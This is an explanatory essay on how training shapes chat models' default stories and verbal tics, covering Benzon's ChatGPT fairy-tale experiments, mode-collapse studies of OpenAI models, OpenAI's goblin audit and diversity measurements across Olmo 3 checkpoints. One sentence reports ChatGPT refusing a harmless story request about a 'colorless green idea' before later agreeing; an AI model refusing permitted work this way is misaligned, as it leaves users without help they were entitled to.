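Benzon found no sad ending among the 100 to 200 answers to the plain and hero requests, but ChatGPT could write one if he asked. *Interactive story-telling with ChatGPT* (2023) prints an example in which Jack unlocks the secret of a sacred mountain. The first sad event comes in the last paragraph, when he finds that raiders have burned his village.

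In the same post, Benzon wrote his own opening paragraph, in which a man hikes through snow to his brother's compound and finds the front door ripped off its hinges. ChatGPT continued it as a kidnapping thriller with no magic, but the hero still rescued the victim and the police still caught the kidnappers. This suggests that ChatGPT's tendency to write happy endings is separate from its tendency to use fairy-tale settings, though one story is weak evidence.

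In October 2023 Benzon shortened the prompt to the single word "story". He collected ten stories in one long session and ten more in fresh sessions. All but one took place in a fairy-tale world. In the exception, a girl named Lily and an artist cover a neighbourhood in chalk drawings. Elara was the heroine of two stories from the long session and five from the fresh ones. Benzon had expected more variety within a session, because the earlier stories then form part of the prompt. The Elara counts are consistent with this, but a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The fresh sessions are the better sample of the default, since each started from the same prompt. All ten produced fairy tales, which is consistent with any true rate of fairy tales above about 70%.

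In his most elaborate experiments, Benzon put a story in the prompt and asked for a similar one with a different hero, to see what else would change. In the original story, a dragon terrorises a kingdom, the knights fail to stop it, and Princess Aurora calms it by singing. Benzon adapted the method from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who compared myths by working out how one could be transformed into another.

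Replacing the hero often changed much of the rest of the story. A hero called Eliezer talked to the monster instead of singing to it. Benzon did not explain the name XP-708-DQ, but ChatGPT made the character a robot that used advanced technology to defeat a witch. Z80-Ω-D23 became a machine in a land of circuits, where the enemy was a virus. When Aurora became a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became a volcano whose heat melted everything. Benzon concluded that the less the new hero resembled Aurora, the more of the story changed.

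The pattern had exceptions. Benzon once replaced the dragon in the source story with an "unaligned robot" and asked for a version about Eliezer. ChatGPT wrote about a dragon instead, and on a second attempt about a sorceress. Earlier versions of the tale were still in the session and may have influenced the output. Benzon also acknowledged that repeating a request might have given a different story, which makes it hard to tell whether a pattern is a rule or due to random sampling.

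### From stories to a story grammar

Benzon's first explanation was that ChatGPT had learned a story grammar, a scheme with places for a hero, an opponent and their actions, and with constraints on which combinations can fill them. ChatGPT chooses one token at a time, yet its stories have a beginning, a middle and an end that fit together, so something in the weights must make later choices depend on earlier ones across a whole story. Benzon later preferred to speak of a story's "trajectory", and conjectured that the network's probabilities are nested, with one level for the whole story, one for its segments and one for sentences. His early post *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT* (2023) attributes the stories' consistency to the network and its training on a very large body of internet text.

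After the twenty stories of October, he interpreted the recurring tale as ChatGPT's prototype of a story, an abstraction over all the stories in its training text, and therefore a clue to the structure of the underlying model. He added that fine-tuning had presumably affected the kinds of stories ChatGPT told.

The claim about coherence and the claim about a prototype need different evidence, because a network can learn well how stories hold together but default to fairy tales only after it is trained to answer requests.

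Commenters on Language Log pressed Benzon on where the structure came from. One, signing as DJL, credited the layers on top of the language model, including hidden text, templates and reinforcement learning. DJL argued that if the language model alone were given the words "tell me a story", the next word would probably be "that". Benzon replied that such layers might prepare the prompt, but the network still wrote the story. DJL was right that a base model need not treat the words as a request, and Benzon was right that the network writes the text. But both spoke as if the chatbot were an unchanged language model with layers on top. Post-training changes the weights themselves, so the network that wrote about Jack was no longer the one pretraining had produced.

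A reader of one of Benzon's posts about Aurora raised a more direct objection: ChatGPT tells stories in the style of a fairy tale or children's parable, and avoiding that style took a lot of work compared with writing fiction with base models like code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model designed for writing code. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence against the prototype claim, because a base model's summary of all stories should show up when the base model writes stories. It is not evidence against the coherence claim, since a war story needs to be as coherent as a fairy tale. However, this is one user's experience, reported without samples or counts.

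Another commenter attributed the happy endings to people, who write fairy tales that way. If Jack kills the giant in nearly every version of "Jack and the Beanstalk", a model that has started telling that story will probably let him win. This could explain the endings, but not why ChatGPT started telling that story. Post-training could explain the choice of opening, as in the "Once" calculation, and the training documents could explain most of what follows.

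### Larger samples from newer chatbots

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested whether chat models can write as different kinds of people. Each prompt described an author by education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, named an audience, and asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story for each of the 1,458 combinations, 4,374 stories in all. Software then grouped stories that shared vocabulary.

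Most stories from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, fitted no coherent group. Stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time, formed many more groups, some as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred no matter what author the prompt described, so the repetition affected the model's steerability as well as its default stories.

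Hamilton attributes the repetition to too much alignment training. By his account, davinci-instruct-beta had learned only from demonstrations, text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo had been fine-tuned further for conversation. But the large change came with gpt-3.5-turbo, and if RLHF were enough to cause the repetition, text-davinci-003 should already have shown it clearly. An outsider cannot tell what else OpenAI changed between those two models. Hamilton also did not include a base model, so the study does not show how repetitive GPT-3 was to begin with.

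For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini for a 1,500-word "potential" story from each of 236 countries, fifty times per country. The great majority of the 11,800 stories have the same plot. The hero lives in or returns to a small town, finds the community losing touch with its past, and revives a tradition or organises an event to put things right. In the American stories, a woman leaves a stressful city job, and sometimes a developer is threatening the old buildings. In the Norwegian stories, the heroine meets forest spirits who warn her of an imbalance with nature. In one story for Ghana, young people have forgotten the traditional dances because of their smartphones, so the heroine holds a festival. The stories contain almost no romance, and real conflicts appear only in softened form.

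Rettberg and Wigers attribute the plot to the training data and compare it to the formula of Hallmark films. They argue that language models leave out unusual cases and amplify common ones because they work from statistical probabilities. But a base model that had learned its training documents perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, would reproduce rare plots as often as they occur in those documents. Something besides next-token prediction must therefore cause the amplification, such as a lower temperature or post-training. The small-town plot may be common in the training text, but Rettberg and Wigers had neither the text nor a base model to check this with.

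### Lighthouses and a woman named Elara

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) is the best comparison with Benzon's results because "Tell me a story" was one of its five prompts, all equally bare. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 48% contained a keeper. 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, which included Elias, Mara, Elara, clockmaker and librarian. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

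The default story is now much less like a fairy tale, but some elements have lasted. Elara, the heroine of seven of Benzon's twenty stories in October 2023, appeared in 13% of the 2026 stories. Villages and old-fashioned trades are still common, and magic still appears, as when one of Gemini's lighthouse keepers tends a captured piece of nebula instead of a lamp. Heroes who help their communities appear in both Benzon's October stories and Rettberg and Wigers's small-town stories. The studies used different models and, for the national stories, a very different prompt, so they do not show one continuous development. They do make it harder to regard the fairy tale as an abstraction over everything people have written, because human storytelling did not shift from fairy tales to lighthouse stories in three years, though the selection of text that developers train on may have changed a good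 deal.

Because Olmo's training data are public, Hamilton and Mimno could search them for the source of the words. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in Olmo's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo's post-training data | Stories Olmo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

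The name Elara is about 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, and about 60 times as common in Olmo's stories as in the post-training fiction. This is strong evidence against the idea that the story a chat model tells most often reflects how often people tell it. Even in the post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer the model toward the safest available stories, since many of the others involve copyrighted characters or adult content, but they did not test this.

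Simple imitation could also explain the lighthouse stories. Their count covers all the stories in the data, whatever request each one answered. Many of those requests must have been specific, since fan fiction is one of the main topics. If the few stories that answered a bare "write a story" were mostly about lighthouses, a model could learn the habit from them, even if lighthouses are rare overall.

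The share of stories with at least one of the eleven words also rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise may not mean that preference training is responsible, because the DPO figure covers only the accepted answers, and what DPO teaches depends on how those differ from the rejected ones. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the comparisons would not teach the model to favour them.

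*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) counted character names in 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Most prompts supplied five pictograms to include in the story in order. By default, the models on average gave their most frequent name to more than a fifth of all named characters. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in every language, but most of the other frequent names differed between languages.

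Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain these names. French was the only language in which one of the five most common character names was also in the top five of the civil register. That name was Leo, which 16.6% of the characters had, compared with 0.7% of babies.

Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. Giving it a list of its twenty most common names to avoid reduced repetition, but other names became common instead. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named characters before, named 78 of them Zorvath. The share of characters with real English names fell from 52% to 20%.

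A different procedure worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and software picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This alone reduced name collisions by 89%. Adding a rule against names that had already become frequent brought them down to 0.4%. The models could evidently produce many more names than appeared in their default stories, so a name's absence from those stories is only weak evidence that a model can't produce it.

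### What an outside observer can infer

The 2025 and 2026 studies have samples large enough to establish a default, but none includes a base model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare "base" and "thinking" variants of four model families, but their "base" variants are ordinary chat models with extended reasoning turned off.

Benzon also could not rule out DJL's suggestion that hidden text favoured certain stories, because he used the public ChatGPT website and could not see the system prompt. Mozo Quesada and colleagues later found the same kind of repetition in open-weight models, where a researcher can inspect the whole prompt. This makes it less likely that hidden text is needed to produce the repetition, but it does not show what the website added to the prompt in 2023.

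Chatbots can also change without notice during research. In January 2023, ChatGPT refused to tell Benzon a story about a "colorless green idea", a phrase from the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. In February it agreed. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, or the difference may have come from random sampling, but there were too few attempts to tell which. Hamilton warned that OpenAI was about to withdraw several of the models he used, which would prevent others from repeating his experiment. The online models in the study of names have changed since it ended in July 2026, so the published stories are now the only record of how those versions behaved.

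Within these limits, Benzon's observations of fairy tales, happy endings and recurring names are sound evidence about the assistant that people used in 2023, including its hidden text. He also claims that the fairy tale is a prototype drawn from all the stories in the training text. That claim is about the base model and its training documents, and his evidence hardly supports it. The Aurora experiments are more informative about the base model. Their prompt contains a complete story, so they test how well the network can adapt a text, which depends less on what it writes by default. A base model could plausibly adapt the story using its knowledge of robots, volcanoes and chocolate. But ChatGPT had also been trained to follow instructions to rewrite text, which could account for part of its success.

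To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. A bare request is a poor prompt for a base model, so its prompts should be the beginnings of documents likely to continue with a story of any kind, such as a heading in a general magazine or a transcript in which one person asks another for a story. The test would need many of these openings because each makes some stories more likely than others, as a children's anthology does with fairy tales and a crime magazine with murders. The researcher would sample stories from both models at the same temperature and have readers classify the settings and endings without knowing which model wrote each story.

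If the base model wrote fairy tales 10% of the time and the chat model 95%, the default would come from post-training. A checkpoint saved after SFT would then show whether demonstrations or preferences contributed more. If the base model already wrote fairy tales most of the time, across many neutral openings, Benzon's prototype would look much more plausible.

The researcher could test the happy ending separately by giving the base and chat models the same first paragraph of a fairy tale and letting them finish it. If the base model's stories also ended happily, the ending would come with the genre. If they ended badly noticeably more often than the chat model's, post-training would have added some of the cheerfulness.

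The Aurora experiments could be tried on the base model with a prompt that contains a few pairs of original and rewritten stories, followed by Aurora's story and the name of a new hero. If the base model also replaced the dragon with a volcano when the hero was a milkshake, the network would have learned that kind of coordination in pretraining. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model may have this ability but not recognise the task.

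Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the ChatGPT of early 2023. Olmo 3 is a practical substitute because its checkpoints are public, but Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished Think model. Even a complete set of samples would not settle Benzon's conjecture that the weights contain something like a plan for the whole story. His sad story about Jack reads like an ordinary adventure until the village burns. We can't tell from the text whether the network represented that ending from the first sentence or arrived at it only in the last paragraph.

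## Two attempts to trace a model's habit to its cause

Samples from a chatbot can show that it has a habit, but finding the stage of training that produced the habit is harder. In 2022 a researcher outside OpenAI noticed that one of the company's models kept giving the same answers, and blamed RLHF, which OpenAI had not used on that model. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, and traced much of the habit to a single reward.

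### A model with a favourite number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, who was then at the AI safety company Conjecture. It compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Janus could see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens through OpenAI's API, which Benzon later could not do on the ChatGPT website.

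When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, even at temperature 1. The reply was that there is no one answer to this question. Many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%. Janus first suspected that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions and was using it too widely.

A stranger case suggested that explanation was too narrow. Janus asked for a story in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. In nearly every version, the narrator walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data can't have contained many stories like this, so Janus concluded that the repetitiveness had spread to kinds of text the training never covered.

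The best-known example is a prompt for a random integer between 0 and 100 that ended just before the answer. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When the prompt was reworded, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70%, compared with about 1% for each number under an even spread. Apart from 42, which often ranked first in both models, its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from text-davinci-002's answers that the base model also preferred 97.

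text-davinci-002 could still produce a flat distribution. When the prompt imitated a Python session, it spread its probability over the numbers more evenly than davinci did. Putting the same code inside a chat brought much of the bias back.

Some readers suggested that training had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. Janus tested this by raising the sampling temperature. Little changed at 1.4. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but until then it stayed close to "there is no one answer". This is good evidence against the suggestion. If training had cut the temperature by a factor of two or more, text sampled at 1.9 would be no more random than the base model's ordinary output. If it had cut the temperature by less, the model's probabilities at temperature 1 would not have been so concentrated.

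Janus also edited replies halfway through and let the model continue. In one test, Janus inserted the claim that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued smoothly from this claim and still ended the reply with the same sentence, word for word. Janus called such endings attractors, and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

For comparison, Janus retold an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Once, the model broke off its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Janus knew what the reward was in this case, but had no such knowledge of text-davinci-002.

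### The wrong training method

The post was originally called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Eleven days after publishing it, Janus issued a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A side note in OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT had already mentioned that the models available to customers were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. Janus had told dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" for months without anyone objecting.

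The correction invalidated Janus's explanation but not the observations. RLHF had seemed a plausible cause because reinforcement learning is known to reduce variety, but Janus had no evidence about how this particular model had been trained.

OpenAI later published an index of its models. As Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that people had scored highly. According to comments on the correction, only answers rated 7 out of 7 qualified.

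This kind of training can also narrow a model. Suppose a model writes evasive and direct answers equally often, and raters give full marks to 60% of the evasive ones and 20% of the direct ones. A model that perfectly imitates the answers that got full marks will be evasive three times as often as it is direct. If that model writes the next batch and the raters judge it the same way, the ratio becomes nine to one. Human preferences shape the result even though the process uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

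The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause. A commenter had asked Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, which models wrote the highly rated answers. He replied that base models had probably written few of them, if any, and that the answers came from a mix of models OpenAI had trained earlier. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits by imitation, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this without the samples.

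### Testing a model that did have RLHF

OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, allowed a more direct test because the company had trained it with PPO against a reward model. Researchers at Conjecture tried Janus's prompts on it in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), and the model did not collapse to 97.

The researchers measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. If all 101 integers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the entropy is 6.7 bits. If one has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, it is 2.9 bits. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts, two of them from Janus. It had the lowest on one further prompt, though the researchers later called that result weaker than they had hoped.

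The researchers also gave the lawyer story to davinci, and the narrator left in six of the first ten completions. That weakens the claim that training caused the early exit. But they sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, and davinci was probably not the base of either instruction model. Commenters pointed out that the right comparison was code-davinci-002, and the researchers switched to it for their main results. Janus had suspected this in a footnote, adding that the two models' random numbers looked much alike.

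The Conjecture researchers argued that their result made sense in theory because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model near its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This argument is weak because even slight differences in reward can produce strong habits when the penalty's coefficient, β, is small, and because the reference model may already be narrow. The researchers added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, showed lower entropy after RLHF on some tasks.

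A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry with these models raised a better objection. The commenter thought text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002, because it kept writing cheerful, greeting-card poems while text-davinci-002 could easily change subject and form. Next-token entropy can miss this difference, since a model may have many ways to phrase each line and still produce the same sort of poem, just as Christiano's model could take many routes to a wedding. One of the researchers had tried to compare whole completions by converting them into vectors and measuring the distances between them, but gave up when similar completions came out far apart.

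text-davinci-002 collapsed without a reinforcement learning stage of its own, while text-davinci-003 went through RLHF without acquiring a favourite number on the prompts tested. Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data and the earlier training stages. Another commenter proposed the proper experiment, training several models by different methods on known data. Repeating the comparison on OpenAI's models was about to get harder, because the company was withdrawing access to code-davinci-002.

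### OpenAI's goblin audit

In April 2026 OpenAI published the system prompt that its coding agent, Codex, used with GPT-5.5. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt included, twice, an instruction that the model never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Readers could infer that the model had been mentioning goblins, but they could not tell from the prompt what had caused the habit.

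OpenAI published the explanation within days, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company had first seen the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

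The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, such as "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

That figure alone does not show that training caused the habit. Nerdy had its own system prompt, which instructed the model to be a playful mentor who acknowledges the world's strangeness, and that instruction might be enough to make a model mention goblins. People who pick a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more than others do.

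OpenAI could go further because it had kept the model's answers from reinforcement learning, along with their rewards. Its researchers used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality immediately stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it was higher for the answers containing either word.

That left a third of the goblin mentions unexplained, because they came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. The researchers tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Training applied the reward only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For instance, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might double from 0.02% to 0.04% without it.

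The training data suggested another way the habit could spread. OpenAI uses some of the answers its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A rewarded tic can therefore end up in those examples, which make the next model more likely to produce it, and the cycle can repeat. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those uses were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

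Janus had none of these records. With similar access to text-davinci-002, Janus could have looked up the training method, counted how many of the top-rated answers began "There is no one answer", and found out which models had written them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that public user reports about today's chatbots can't isolate training mechanisms inside a company's service. In one case they review, Xiaomi replaced a model but kept its name, so even two samples with the same label may come from different weights.

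### What the audit left open

The comparison of rewards shows that answers with creatures tended to score higher, but not that the creatures caused the higher scores. OpenAI also doesn't say how much higher they were. Goblins probably appear more often in playful answers, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. The rewriting method of Bharadwaj and colleagues could separate the two effects by removing only the goblin from a playful answer and scoring it again. The model would learn to mention goblins in either case, but the right fix to the reward might differ.

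The first goblin metaphors are still unexplained. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already writes at least occasionally, and OpenAI notes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The audit doesn't report how often the base model used such metaphors, so it doesn't show whether they came from pretraining, an earlier round of post-training or the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI also says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training to other conversations. Transfer would produce the parallel rise, but so would any other change that made mentions of goblins more likely everywhere. One reward stood out in the audit, which makes a separate cause less likely.

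Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in small open-weight models and found that it does not always spread to other system prompts. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt, then tested them with that prompt and with others. When the training prompt was the opening line of Nerdy's system prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate of goblin mentions 62 percentage points higher than with the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with others.

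The effect of persona training depended heavily on earlier training. After fine-tuning with persona prompts alone, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. Zhao and colleagues then repeated this on models that had first learned the habit with no system prompt, and the figures rose to 72.8% and 68.0%. The first round of training accounted for about 46 points of the 68.0%, and the persona training added the other 22 or so, even though its prompt was absent from those conversations.

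This fits OpenAI's account of a loop fairly well. Once goblins had entered the general fine-tuning data, the habit may have spread more easily when Nerdy was rewarded for mentioning them. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, with a goblin in every example, while OpenAI's models learned it from a reward that only sometimes favoured creatures. The experiment therefore shows that training history can matter this much, but doesn't establish that it did in GPT-5.4.

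To measure each cause, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models, one without the Nerdy reward and another without the goblins in its fine-tuning data. It reports no such experiment. It removed the reward and also filtered the data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show which change did more. The fall in mentions after it retired Nerdy in March 2026 doesn't show this either, because removing a personality that produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions would cut the total by about that much even if the weights stayed the same.

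GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so Codex needed a hidden instruction banning goblins. Anyone who counts goblins in Codex's output is therefore measuring the combined effect of the model and the ban. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so in this case outsiders can at least repeat the count without it.

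## Comparing the base model with its trained versions

Some developers of open-weight models, unlike OpenAI, publish a checkpoint from every stage of training. Anyone can therefore give the same prompts to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the later versions, and see where the answers change. Most studies of this kind measure how varied the answers are. In these studies, much of the loss of variety that people attribute to RLHF happens during SFT, especially for stories.

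### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied RLHF in the narrow sense. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran PPO with β = 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries of each post from both the SFT model and the RLHF model at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning.

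Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. The chosen summaries varied at least as much from post to post as the SFT model's ordinary summaries on two of three measures, while the RLHF model's varied slightly less. The raters' preferences alone therefore don't explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

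The study has no figures for the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, though they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers. They also found that a stronger KL penalty made the summaries less varied, although in theory it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The formula for the best solution therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of changing β in practice.

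In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from Llama 2 base models and their chat versions, then lined up the answers with software that biologists use to align genetic sequences. The chat models' answers shared long passages, often in the same order. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the chat models' answers to a prompt. For a prompt about gene editing, the base model's answers shared no such passages, even though the team had sampled it more conservatively to make its overall variety of wording similar to the chat model's.

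Li and colleagues call the shared passages anchor spans and suggest that the spans work like an outline, keeping a long answer coherent. The chat models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced the spans.

Other researchers confirmed the general pattern in 2025. West and Potts reported in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models gave more varied output than aligned ones, and *Artificial Hivemind* reported that assistants of many families and sizes gave very similar answers. Neither finding shows which training stage is responsible.

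### Measuring variety

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown by stage. They scored each set of 16 answers to a prompt in four ways.

The measure of wording diversity counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the set of answers and adjusts for length. The measure of semantic diversity uses a separate network called Sentence-BERT, which turns each answer into a vector, or list of numbers. Similar texts have vectors that are close together. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers' vectors. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they have nothing in common.

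The Vendi score uses the same vectors to estimate how many distinct answers the set effectively contains, from 1 to 16. Suppose a model writes eight identical stories about a lighthouse and eight identical stories about a war, and the two stories are completely dissimilar. Semantic diversity is then 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. With fifteen lighthouse stories and one war story, the figures fall to 0.125 and about 1.26. Both measures depend on the same vectors, so one does not independently confirm the other.

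For logical diversity, a classifier estimates whether sentences in one answer imply or contradict sentences in another. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, and a score above 1 means they contradict each other more than they agree.

None of these measures separates useful from useless variety. An off-topic answer raises semantic diversity just as a new idea does.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

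Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family: the base model, the Think and Instruct models after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics, usually with 500 prompts each. The team scored only the Think models' final answers, leaving out their reasoning.

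The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Task | Think: SFT / DPO / RL | Think keeps | Instruct: SFT / DPO / RL | Instruct keeps | RL-Zero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 / −4 / +4 | 38% | −38 / −23 / −5 | 34% | 93% |
| Stories | −56 / −6 / −1 | 37% | −49 / −9 / −4 | 37% | 100% |
| Contested topics | −75 / −3 / +1 | 22% | −65 / −11 / −1 | 22% | 95% |
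| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 / −8 / +11 | 33% | −20 / −53 / −1 | 26% | 71% |
| Algebra | −63 / +5 / +1 | 43% | −10 / −42 / −9 | 39% | 95% |
| Grade-school mathematics | −64 / −6 / 0 | 30% | −39 / +21 / −37 | 45% | 95% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, when it learned from answers that two other models had written. DPO then removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity, compared with 37% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to each model's state before DPO. They argue that Think's answers were already so alike that the model distinguished little between the accepted and rejected answers in a pair.

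The Instruct figures are easy to misread because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Think's SFT had reduced semantic diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to Instruct's dataset, which drew on more sources than Think's. That is plausible, but they did not vary the sources alone. Instruct's data also left out reasoning traces and added function calls, and further training of any kind might increase diversity in a model that has lost so much of it.

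The effect of each training stage also varies by task. In the Instruct line, SFT accounts for most of the loss on stories and contested topics, while DPO accounts for most of it on news summaries and algebra. DPO removed 23 points on average but only 9 from stories, so the average would mislead someone studying chatbot fiction.

DPO was the only stage in either line that used preferences. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so neither line went through RLHF in the narrow sense. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, but it cut Instruct's variety on grade-school mathematics by 37 points. Evidently, it can sharply reduce a model's variety on a task it directly rewards.

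The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but on many tasks they had changed very little. They got 50 to 61% of grade-school problems right on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. None of their rewards concerned fiction, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce a model's variety on every task, but they don't show what would happen if a reward model scored the stories.

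Sampling settings don't explain the losses in diversity. The base model's average semantic diversity was 0.32 at the settings the team used for every model and 0.37 at its own recommended settings, so the comparison slightly understates the gap. The base model's late training on instructions may also have reduced its diversity before post-training began.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

The base model's output varied most when it wrote stories, with a Vendi score of 6.9 for 16 attempts at the same prompt. Both finished assistants scored 2.6. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

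Wording, by contrast, became more varied. On stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, and other open-ended tasks showed the same pattern. Part of the increase comes from the low temperature, which suits the base model badly. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36, still less than half of Think's score. Two stories from the assistant may share few phrases and still be much the same story, so anyone who measured only distinct phrases would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

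The logical scores for stories stayed above 1 in both assistants, so the stories still contradicted one another in their details. For example, two stories may follow the same plot, but the heroine is a baker in one and a librarian in the other.

GPT-4.1 mini also rated the narrower stories as better, choosing the finished assistants' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Most of this improvement came during SFT, the same stage as the loss of variety. After SFT alone, Instruct already won 93% of comparisons and Think won 97%.

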